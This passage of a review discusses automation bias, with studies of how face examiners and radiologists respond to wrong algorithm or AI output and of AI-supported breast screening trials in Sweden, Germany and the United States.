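A study led by P. Jonathon Phillips (2018) supports a more favourable view of combining human and machine judgements. The University of Maryland's *UMD Study Validates Face Recognition Experts, But Shows Humans Perform Best* reports that 184 people rated 20 very difficult pairs of face images on a seven-point scale. They included 57 forensic facial examiners, who have the highest level of professional training, as well as fingerprint examiners and students with no training in faces. The facial examiners were much more accurate than the untrained groups, and the best algorithm was about as accurate as the examiners. Combining an examiner's judgement with the algorithm's gave the highest accuracy.

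The examiner and the algorithm judged each pair separately and their ratings were then averaged, although the press release calls the algorithm a "partner". Suppose an examiner rates a pair +1 on a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same), and the algorithm's score converts to −3. The average is −1, so the combined answer is "different". If the examiner had said +3 and the algorithm −1, the average would have been +1 and the answer "same". When the two disagree, the more certain judgement determines the answer. Neither influences the other, unlike in the experiments where people saw the algorithm's verdict before giving their final answer.

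The two sets of findings are compatible, and the practical dispute is about whether pooling can replace review. Pooling works best when the person and the algorithm make different errors. Carragher and Hancock found that pairs the algorithm scored less clearly tended to be harder for people too, with a correlation of 0.56 for pairs showing one person but only 0.27 in magnitude for pairs showing two. A human judgement may therefore add more for pairs showing two people, where the danger is a false match. But averaging can outweigh a person's well-founded objection. Algorithms occasionally match two people who are obviously of different sexes, and Carragher and Hancock say that a pooled system would still need a way for someone to flag such errors. Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police pool judgements in practice.

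None of the face experiments described here that displayed a verdict or a score used trained examiners, so their error rates apply most directly to agencies without trained examiners. Many users in the United States are untrained. Citing a 2023 government audit, Stewart and Kukucka report that only 5 percent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

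Training also has limits. In a study that Merino and colleagues describe, 17 forensic experts were right on 94 to 99 percent of pairs with the clearest surveillance images but only 45 to 54 percent of those with the worst. Greater accuracy also may not protect an examiner from suggestion. Fingerprint examiners in an experiment by Dror and Charlton (2006) reversed 17 percent of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. It is an open question whether a similarity score would sway a trained facial examiner as much as it sways a student.

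Laboratory tasks differ from casework in ways that could push the results in either direction. Volunteers' mistakes have no real consequences, so real reviewers may be more careful. But pressure from a detective waiting for a name could also make a real reviewer readier to find a match. A forensic examiner may have months to study a pair of faces and can call it inconclusive, while a border officer has seconds. A 20-minute experiment also can't reproduce habits that officers may form at work. Howard and colleagues say that most of the travellers an airport system rejects probably have an innocent explanation, so officers may get used to waving them through.

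Stewart and Kukucka propose hiding scores and criminal records until a reviewer has written down her own judgement, and having a colleague who doesn't know her answer repeat the comparison. Writing down a judgement first is evidently not enough, since the volunteers in the London and time-pressure experiments did so and still misused the verdicts. Stewart and Kukucka also propose that agencies measure errors in real casework by adding a few faces to each candidate list that cannot be right, such as those of people who died before the crime. An agency would know that any reviewer who picked one had made a mistake, and over many searches it could estimate how often its reviewers identify the wrong person.

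## Experiments with radiologists given wrong AI output

Most participants in the face-matching experiments were students or other volunteers. Radiologists have years of training in reading medical images, and several teams have tested whether that training keeps them from being misled by wrong AI output.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS. A rating of 1 or 2 means there is no sign of cancer, 3 means a finding is probably harmless, 4 means it is suspicious, and 5 means it is very likely to be cancer. Raising a rating from 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan.

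Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 incorrect. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

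| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of error that leads to needless tests.

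Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the study compares different mammograms rather than the same ones with and without AI. Those with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a larger online experiment. 92 radiologists from Iran and Europe rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, with AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists were right 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong. Overall they were right 64 percent of the time, less than the 73 percent they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were wrong 70 percent of the time.

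Experience made no significant difference in this study, perhaps because few participants were specialists, and more than half read fewer than 10 mammograms a week. Warnings made no significant difference either. Some radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, others about its strengths, and others about both, but the groups made similar numbers of errors. A general warning doesn't help a reader identify which suggestions are wrong.

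The harm from a wrong rating depends on whether it changes the patient's care. A radiologist who lowers a rating from 5 to 4 because of the AI will still send the patient for a biopsy, but lowering it from 4 to 3 may delay the diagnosis by months. Studies that record whether the radiologist would call the patient back give a better idea of the harm than studies that record only ratings.

### Cancers the AI leaves unmarked

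Screening software often marks suspicious spots instead of suggesting a rating for the whole breast, so it can mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this at the University of Nottingham with 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial system, while a device tracked their eye movements. Lunit marked every region it scored at 10 or more on a 100-point scale of suspicion.

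The AI's errors were real, but the researchers had chosen cases to include many of them. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and put false marks on 14 healthy ones. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it, so a typical reader found 10 of them alone and 5 or 6 with the AI.

Readers did better with the AI even on the 14 healthy cases it had falsely marked, where their median specificity rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram carried three false marks. Six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area on it without the AI, but only two did with it.

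One reason for the difference is that a false mark gives the reader only one place to check, while a missing mark leaves her both breasts to search. The marks also carried scores, which on the healthy woman's mammogram were only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. With scores this low, some of the false marks may have reassured readers who were already worried about those spots.

The eye-tracking data offer some evidence that readers searched less with AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But over a 30-second reading, the difference is about one fixation, which hardly seems enough to explain four or five missed cancers. Some readers probably looked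 straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The order of the two rounds may also have influenced the results. In both groups of cases, the readers were less likely to call a woman back when they had the AI, as if they had adopted a stricter criterion. The AI may have made them stricter, but so may seeing the same mammograms again. If half of the readers had started with the AI, the researchers could have separated the two effects.

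*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with computer-aided detection (CAD), the software that marked mammograms before modern AI. Of the cancers that CAD missed, readers working without it identified 46 percent, while a separate group using it identified 21 percent.

In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists used chest X-rays to decide whether each of 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists did this once without AI and three times with a sham system that was wrong on 12 X-rays. In its simplest form, the system displayed only the word "Normal" or "Abnormal". The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions in each of the three experiments when the software was wrong.

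| Experiment | Software's error | Wrong without software | Wrong with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Missed cancer | 54 | 79 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Missed cancer | 3 | 33 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | False alarm | 51 | 86 |
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | 29 | 61 |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarm | 79 | 61 |

In all three experiments, readers missed more cancers when the software had missed them too. The results for false alarms conflict. The software gave Bernstein's radiologists only the label "Abnormal", with no location or score, so they had nothing specific to refute. They were also deciding about a follow-up scan, and agreeing to one may have seemed the cautious choice. The percentages for missed cancers are imprecise because they come from only four X-rays and five radiologists.

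Experience may help readers more with false AI marks than with missing ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on scans of the brain's arteries, some with false AI marks on normal vessels. Inexperienced readers rated those falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. The Nottingham readers also had long experience, but it evidently helped them less when the AI had marked nothing.

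### What correct marks do

The narrower search can also help. In the eye-tracking experiment mentioned earlier, 12 radiologists covered less of the breast but looked longer at lesions when they had AI. The AI was mostly right, and with it their average sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 percent (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the improvement in the combined measure was.

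In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers says that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them read clearly normal cases faster, while high scores prompted them to look more carefully. The same reassurance could have done harm in Nottingham, where the AI left 14 of the 40 cancers unmarked.

Whether the AI helps overall depends largely on how many cancers it misses. Suppose it misses 10 in every 100, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 points, as it did in Nottingham. Readers then miss about 3 cancers they would otherwise have found. They still find more cancers overall if the AI's marks help them find at least 4 more among the other 90, which seems achievable given Gommers' results. If the AI misses 35 in every 100, the share in the Nottingham test set, readers miss about 11 more and would have to make up for them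 among the other 65.

In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe notes that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it in Gommers' study, and concludes that they "could have had more faith in this AI". In the Nottingham cases where the AI missed the cancer, readers should have trusted it less. A reader looking at a single mammogram that the AI left unmarked can't tell whether to trust the AI more or less.

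### Heat maps and boxes

A heat map could give radiologists more to check. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, 2026) tested this with Grad-CAM, the method that did little to help people recognise misclassified birds. Six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms without AI, then with an AI's suggested ratings, and finally with both the ratings and heat maps.

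AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers moved the AI's rating up or down by one category in 30 percent of the cases without telling the radiologists. In half of those cases, the radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding. In the other half, they gave their own rating first and could then revise it.

| Effect of wrong advice | AI rating only | AI rating and heat map |
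|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it came first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first rating to match it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

When wrong advice came first, the least experienced readers followed it in 41.7 percent of cases without heat maps and 20.0 percent with them. The most experienced readers followed it in 30.0 percent of cases without heat maps and about one case in six with them.

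The heat maps appear to have halved the problem, but the researchers' adjusted statistical model gives a smaller effect. In that model, the odds of following advice that came first were 0.56 times as high with heat maps as without them. That would lower the rate from 36.1 percent to about 24 percent, rather than to 18.

Even the smaller effect may not be due to the heat maps. The heat-map session came last, when the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice. The three sessions were held at least a month apart, between March and June 2024, so the radiologists are unlikely to have remembered many images. But in the previous session they had read 200 mammograms with an AI that was wrong at least 30 percent of the time, and they may have learned to distrust it. On the unaltered cases, accuracy was 86.2 percent without AI and 90.1 percent with the AI and heat maps. Distrust alone would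 not produce that gain, though practice could have contributed.

The heat maps may also have revealed some of the planted errors. The researchers changed the AI's rating, but if they left the heat maps as the model had made them, each map still reflected the original output. For example, if the model had correctly rated a healthy breast 2 and the researchers raised the rating to 3, the map might show no particular hot spot, giving the reader reason to doubt the 3. If the model had made the error itself, the map would probably highlight the tissue that had misled it. How much the maps revealed is uncertain, since a lesion rated 3 and one rated 4 could produce much the same map.

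Rezazade and colleagues avoided order effects by assigning radiologists to groups at random. One group had only the AI's rating, a second also had a heat map, and a third had both plus a chart of lesion features such as shape and density. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants opened the heat maps in 83 percent of the cases where they were available, but looked at the feature charts for more than two seconds in only 9 percent.

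A senior radiologist had drawn those heat maps by hand, colouring the area most likely to be abnormal. If the maps were accurate where the AI's rating was wrong, they should have helped readers notice the conflict, but there was no clear benefit. However, the study's 92 participants were split among seven groups of about 13, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Taken together, the two studies don't settle whether heat maps help radiologists catch errors.

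Filippo Pesapane, who led the study with the better result, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that a heat map shows where the model responded but not why. He adds that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and recommends treating it as a reason to look again.

In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists missed 33 percent of the cancers that a sham AI had called normal when the AI drew no boxes, but 21 percent when it drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal. The X-rays it called normal had no boxes in either case, so the boxes can't have pointed to those cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved readers effort on the other X-rays, so they could put more effort into searching the ones without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen the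 same X-rays three times, and that could also explain the improvement.

### Reading first and keeping a record

In Pesapane's experiment, readers changed a correct first rating after seeing the AI's advice in 33.9 percent of the cases where that advice was wrong, almost as often as they followed wrong advice shown before they gave a rating. This result gives little support to his recommendation that trainees form their own reading before they open the AI's output, which he calls the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on its answer.

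The true rate of harmful changes is probably higher than 33.9 percent, because readers could abandon a correct rating only if they had first given one. If first ratings were correct in 86 percent of these cases, as on the unaltered mammograms without AI, then readers abandoned about 39 percent of their correct ratings. The rate for advice that came first may include cases where the reader would have chosen the same wrong rating without the AI, since radiologists often differ by one category.

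The radiologists in Rezazade's study saw the AI's rating only if they clicked a button, which they tended to do in the second half of their time on each mammogram. Most had therefore looked at the images for a while before seeing the rating, and wrong ratings still misled them. But they did not have to commit to an answer first. Kunar's study is still the better evidence for reading first, because its untrained volunteers missed fewer cancers when they searched the images before seeing the AI's marks.

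A British trial may show whether seeing the AI's output first changes how clinicians read chest X-rays. According to the National School of Healthcare Science, clinicians will wear eye-tracking glasses and read the same X-rays in two sessions, seeing the AI's output first in one and the original image first in the other. The researchers will vary the order of the sessions and sort the results by whether the AI missed something or raised a false alarm. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Timing in Chest X-ray Interpretation Using Eye-Tracking (CREAITED)* lists the trial as still enrolling.

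Thomas Dratsch has suggested, according to RSNA, that automation bias might decrease if radiologists felt accountable for their own decisions. Bernstein and colleagues found that one kind of accountability can increase it. Radiologists agreed with 86.0 percent of the AI's false alarms when told that its result would stay in the patient's file, and with 80.5 percent when told that it would be deleted. The researchers suspect that agreeing with the AI seems safer when a record of disagreement could later come out in court. The effect was small, and the corresponding difference for missed cancers could be due to chance, but the radiologists in the experiment did not face a real lawsuit.

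### Drafts of the report

Vision-language models can also write a first draft of the radiologist's report. A draft contains many claims, and the radiologist has to correct the false ones and add what is missing.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested draft reports with planted errors. One radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from a draft for half of them and from a standard template for the other half. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports, then put one to three errors into half of the drafts, such as an invented or missing finding. The platform highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was true.

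The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report started from a draft (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 per report started from a template (about 11 in 29), a difference that could be due to chance. About 15 of the 30 drafts had contained at least one planted error, so the readers must have corrected many of these errors, unless most were trivial.

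This result is more encouraging than those for marks and ratings. A reader can check a sentence such as "small pleural effusion" against the scan, and the highlighting showed her which sentences to check. But it did not help with missing findings, because the draft had only ordinary statements that all was well in their place. The template has the same weakness, because it describes every organ as normal until the reader changes it. The study did not report how many planted errors of each kind went uncorrected, and three readers were too few to detect a moderate increase in errors. One of the three also took longer on average with the drafts. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops radiology AI, and one is a co-founder.

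Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of two medical students and six trainee radiologists in Germany as they reported on 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in their own words, on a blank form, and on a form that an AI had already filled in. The table shows how well their reports agreed with a panel of six experts (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and how long their eyes rested on each X-ray.

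| | Own words | Blank form | AI-filled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, less experienced | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Agreement, more experienced | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Seconds on the X-ray, less experienced | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Seconds on the X-ray, more experienced | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The AI-filled form made the less experienced readers as accurate as the others. They spent less than a third as long looking at the X-ray with it as they did when writing in their own words. Part of that reduction came from using a form at all, and the further drop from the blank form to the AI-filled one was not statistically significant. The readers used the AI-filled form last, so practice may have contributed too.

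The AI alone scored 0.81. The researchers take the readers' lower score as a sign that the readers examined the AI's entries critically. The readers changed some entries, but would have agreed more with the experts if they had changed none. The researchers had described the AI as a work in progress that could make mistakes, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it.

The forms had a fixed list of findings, and readers paid less attention to parts of the X-ray that the list did not cover, including the tops of the lungs. A collapsed lung often shows up there but was not on the list. The study scored only the listed findings, so it could not detect whether readers missed more of the unlisted findings.

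Radiologists may also check AI drafts less as they get used to them. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a 2025 study by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues in which five radiologists reviewed AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. During the study, the share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6 to 60.2 percent, and their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

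The radiologists may have accepted more drafts because they stopped making unimportant style changes, or because they stopped looking as closely. We can't tell which without knowing whether the extra drafts they accepted were right. The researchers say that growing comfort with the drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and they call for studies in real clinics. The radiologists were at least still distinguishing between drafts, since they accepted more of them for normal X-rays (68.9 percent) than for abnormal ones (52.6 percent).

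### Persuasive explanations

A language model can also explain its diagnoses. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) note that these explanations can help physicians understand and verify a diagnosis. Explanations can also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from OpenAI's models. GPT-5, given a radiologist's written description of the images, was right 76 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right 27 percent of the time. The written descriptions can't explain the whole difference, because the models were also different. The researchers also scored the quality of each explanation.

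Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct diagnosis but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers accepted 40 percent of wrong diagnoses that came with a weaker explanation, they would accept 53 percent with a stronger one. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower the same 40 percent to about 26 percent.

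In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model misdiagnosed it as synovial sarcoma and supported this by describing a well-defined nodule that took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. The researchers rated the explanation 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a dangerous fungal infection and gave an excellent explanation. Three of the five readers had first chosen a different diagnosis, but all five ended with the right one.

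The explanation in the tumour case was hard to check against the scan because it could be accurate and still not settle the diagnosis. A radiologist can confirm that a nodule is well defined and takes up contrast dye, but to reject the diagnosis she has to know which other conditions can look like that.

### Error rates and other test conditions

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in a working clinic. It was wrong in 13 percent of Bernstein's cases, about 30 percent of Dratsch's and Pesapane's, and 47 percent of Taib's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns that Dratsch's figures cannot be applied directly to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated and because it was wrong so often.

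The figures are still useful as rates per wrong suggestion. If readers follow 36 percent of wrong suggestions and 30 percent of suggestions are wrong, they will make this error in about 11 cases in 100. If only 5 percent of suggestions are wrong, they will make it in about 2. But readers may follow a larger share of wrong suggestions when these are rare, because a radiologist whose software has been right for weeks may check less carefully than one who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes. If she followed 60 percent of wrong suggestions, a 5 percent error rate would lead to 3 wrong cases in 100.

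The test sets also had a far higher proportion of cancer cases than routine screening does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used one cancer for every healthy case even in their study of this problem, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, and two thirds of the Nottingham cases had cancer. Because people miss more targets when targets are rare, a reader in routine screening may be even more inclined to believe that an unmarked mammogram is normal.

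The effect of having no real patient is harder to judge. In Evans and colleagues' comparison, radiologists working without AI missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. Bernstein's radiologists often took part on days set aside for research or paperwork, and were probably less tired than during a clinical shift.

Almost every study had few readers, which limits precision, especially in comparisons by experience. Pesapane's three experience groups had two radiologists each, so one unusually trusting person could produce much of the difference between groups. The direction of the main result is more certain, because separate teams in several countries found that readers did worse when the AI was wrong.

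Experienced radiologists may become more vulnerable to an AI's errors as they get used to it performing well. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, points out that an update to the AI or the mammography machine could change the AI's accuracy without radiologists noticing. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represents its patients. Such tests would show whether the AI had begun to miss more cancers, but not how many of those cancers the hospital's radiologists were still finding.

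## AI in hospital use: screening trials and report drafting

Reader studies measure what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, while trials in working clinics can measure whether patients are better or worse off overall. The largest of these trials are in breast screening.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. AI can give each mammogram a risk score, which the clinic uses to decide whether one radiologist reads it or two. It can also mark suspicious spots for radiologists to check.

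### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI in both ways. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The system also placed marks on mammograms scoring 8 or more, but these stayed hidden until the end of the reading.

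The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer because the AI gave it a low score, it may later appear as an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates after two years of follow-up, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

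| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but this result is less certain, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The AI passed the test the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent.

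Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it can rise even if few interval cancers are prevented. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening round or would never have made the woman ill. Early treatment may help women whose cancer would have been found later, but it only harms those who would never have become ill from it.

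The radiologists didn't accept everything the AI flagged. The researchers had told them to recall women whose scores were in about the top 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 490 of the first 80,000 women in the trial were in this group. The radiologists recalled only 189 of them (39 percent), of whom 136 had cancer.

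It is harder to tell how carefully the radiologists read the mammograms that the AI considered safe. They found 6 cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. The researchers hoped the scores would create a "beneficial bias", making readers less suspicious of low-risk mammograms, which would reduce false alarms, and more suspicious of high-risk ones. In signal detection terms, they wanted to shift the reader's criterion to suit each case. But the same bias makes readers more likely to miss a cancer that the AI has scored low. Lång and colleagues also warn that proof of safety could itself eventually lead to over-reliance.

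### The German study

PRAIM, a study in Germany's national screening programme, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose for each mammogram whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in advance. If a radiologist saw nothing wrong on a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed her where to look, and she could change her decision or reject the alert.

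After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The raw figures were less favourable, with detection at 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and recall at 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms it had labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which partly explains the difference. The researchers gave more weight to groups of readers who had used both kinds of software, and their result held up under several other methods, but such adjustment is still weaker evidence than random assignment. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the viewer.

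In routine care, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and rejected 1,156 of them. The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12 percent of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, but the researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

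### General radiologists in the United States

In the United States, each mammogram is usually read by one radiologist, often one who is not a breast specialist. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. The 60 general radiologists in the study found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, up from 3.76 before they used it. The 35 breast specialists found 4.76 with AI, which was not a statistically significant change.

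Axente (2026) explains in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, an announcement from the AI's developer, DeepHealth, that the system also sent suspicious examinations to another expert for review when the radiologist had not recalled the woman. Some of the general radiologists' gain may therefore come from a second human reader. The share of women they recalled also rose, from 9.06 to 10.40 percent, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, compared with about one in MASAI.

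The study compared a period before the AI was introduced with one after, so other changes between them could have affected the results. It also had no data on interval cancers. The lead researcher works for DeepHealth.

### The lesson of computer-aided detection

In the earlier period of the American study, the radiologists were using the older marking software, computer-aided detection (CAD), according to *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, an abstract of the research. CAD spread widely in the United States before large studies had measured its effect on patients, and those studies did not find the expected benefit.

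Lång and colleagues write that the use of computer-aided detection (CAD) in screening "could ultimately not be justified". They cite a study by Fenton and colleagues in which detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so, rose 34 percent after CAD was introduced. That rise could have been chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not increase. CAD also led to more false alarms and higher costs.

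A rise in detection is therefore not enough to show that AI helps patients. It also matters which cancers the AI finds and whether fewer appear later. MASAI looks better than CAD did on the first point. Of its 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of the most common in situ cancer. PRAIM's results are closer to CAD's. It found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

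Early trials also study radiologists while the software is new to them, so the measured effects may not last. Eisemann and colleagues describe their data as coming from a learning phase and say that the way radiologists work with the AI may change.

### How a trial can succeed while readers defer

The trials are consistent with the reader studies. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have a cancer that screening finds or that appears within two years. That rate, 0.8 percent, is within the range of 0.71 to 1.22 percent in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review. Without AI, radiologists find 60 of the 80, or 75 percent, which is close to the sensitivity in MASAI's control group.

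Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Transpara gave its highest score to 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and to 45 percent of interval cancers. At rates of 90 and 45 percent, the AI would flag 54 of the 60 cancers that radiologists would find anyway and 9 of the 20 they would miss.

Suppose the radiologists accept the AI's flag on 6 of those 9 cancers and still find the other 54 it flags. Suppose also that their success on cancers the AI doesn't flag falls in the same proportion as in the Nottingham experiment, where sensitivity dropped from 71 to 39 percent. They then find about 3 of the 6 unflagged cancers they would have found alone.

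| Cancers among 10,000 women | Number | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags, radiologists would find alone | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| AI flags, radiologists would miss alone | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| AI doesn't flag, radiologists would find alone | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| AI doesn't flag, radiologists would miss alone | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 63 |

Screening finds 3 more cancers overall, even though radiologists miss cancers in 3 women by deferring to the AI. Interval cancers fall by 15 percent, from 20 to 17. If the radiologists had never deferred, interval cancers would have fallen by 30 percent, to 14. Both reductions are consistent with MASAI's data, so the trial can't show whether its radiologists deferred. The example also simplifies the trial, in which mammograms with low scores were read by one radiologist instead of two.

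With a weaker AI, the same behaviour could do net harm. If the AI flagged only 42 of the 60 cancers that radiologists would find alone and 6 of the 20 they would miss, they would find 4 extra cancers but miss 8 they would have found without it. An AI that performs well in tests may also need adjusting when it reaches a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system in Britain's National Health Service, found that the system was more sensitive than the first human reader on past mammograms (54.1 percent compared with 43.7). When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data had changed enough that they had to reset its threshold.

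PRAIM offers weak evidence that radiologists defer to AI in real screening. Among women whose mammograms the AI had labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Radiologists may have overlooked the other 16 or so because of the label. But the numbers are small, women were not randomly assigned to the groups, and some radiologists may have switched to other software when a mammogram labelled normal looked suspicious to them. Even if deference explains the whole difference, far more cancers (204) were diagnosed after safety-net alerts.

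### Drafted reports at Northwestern

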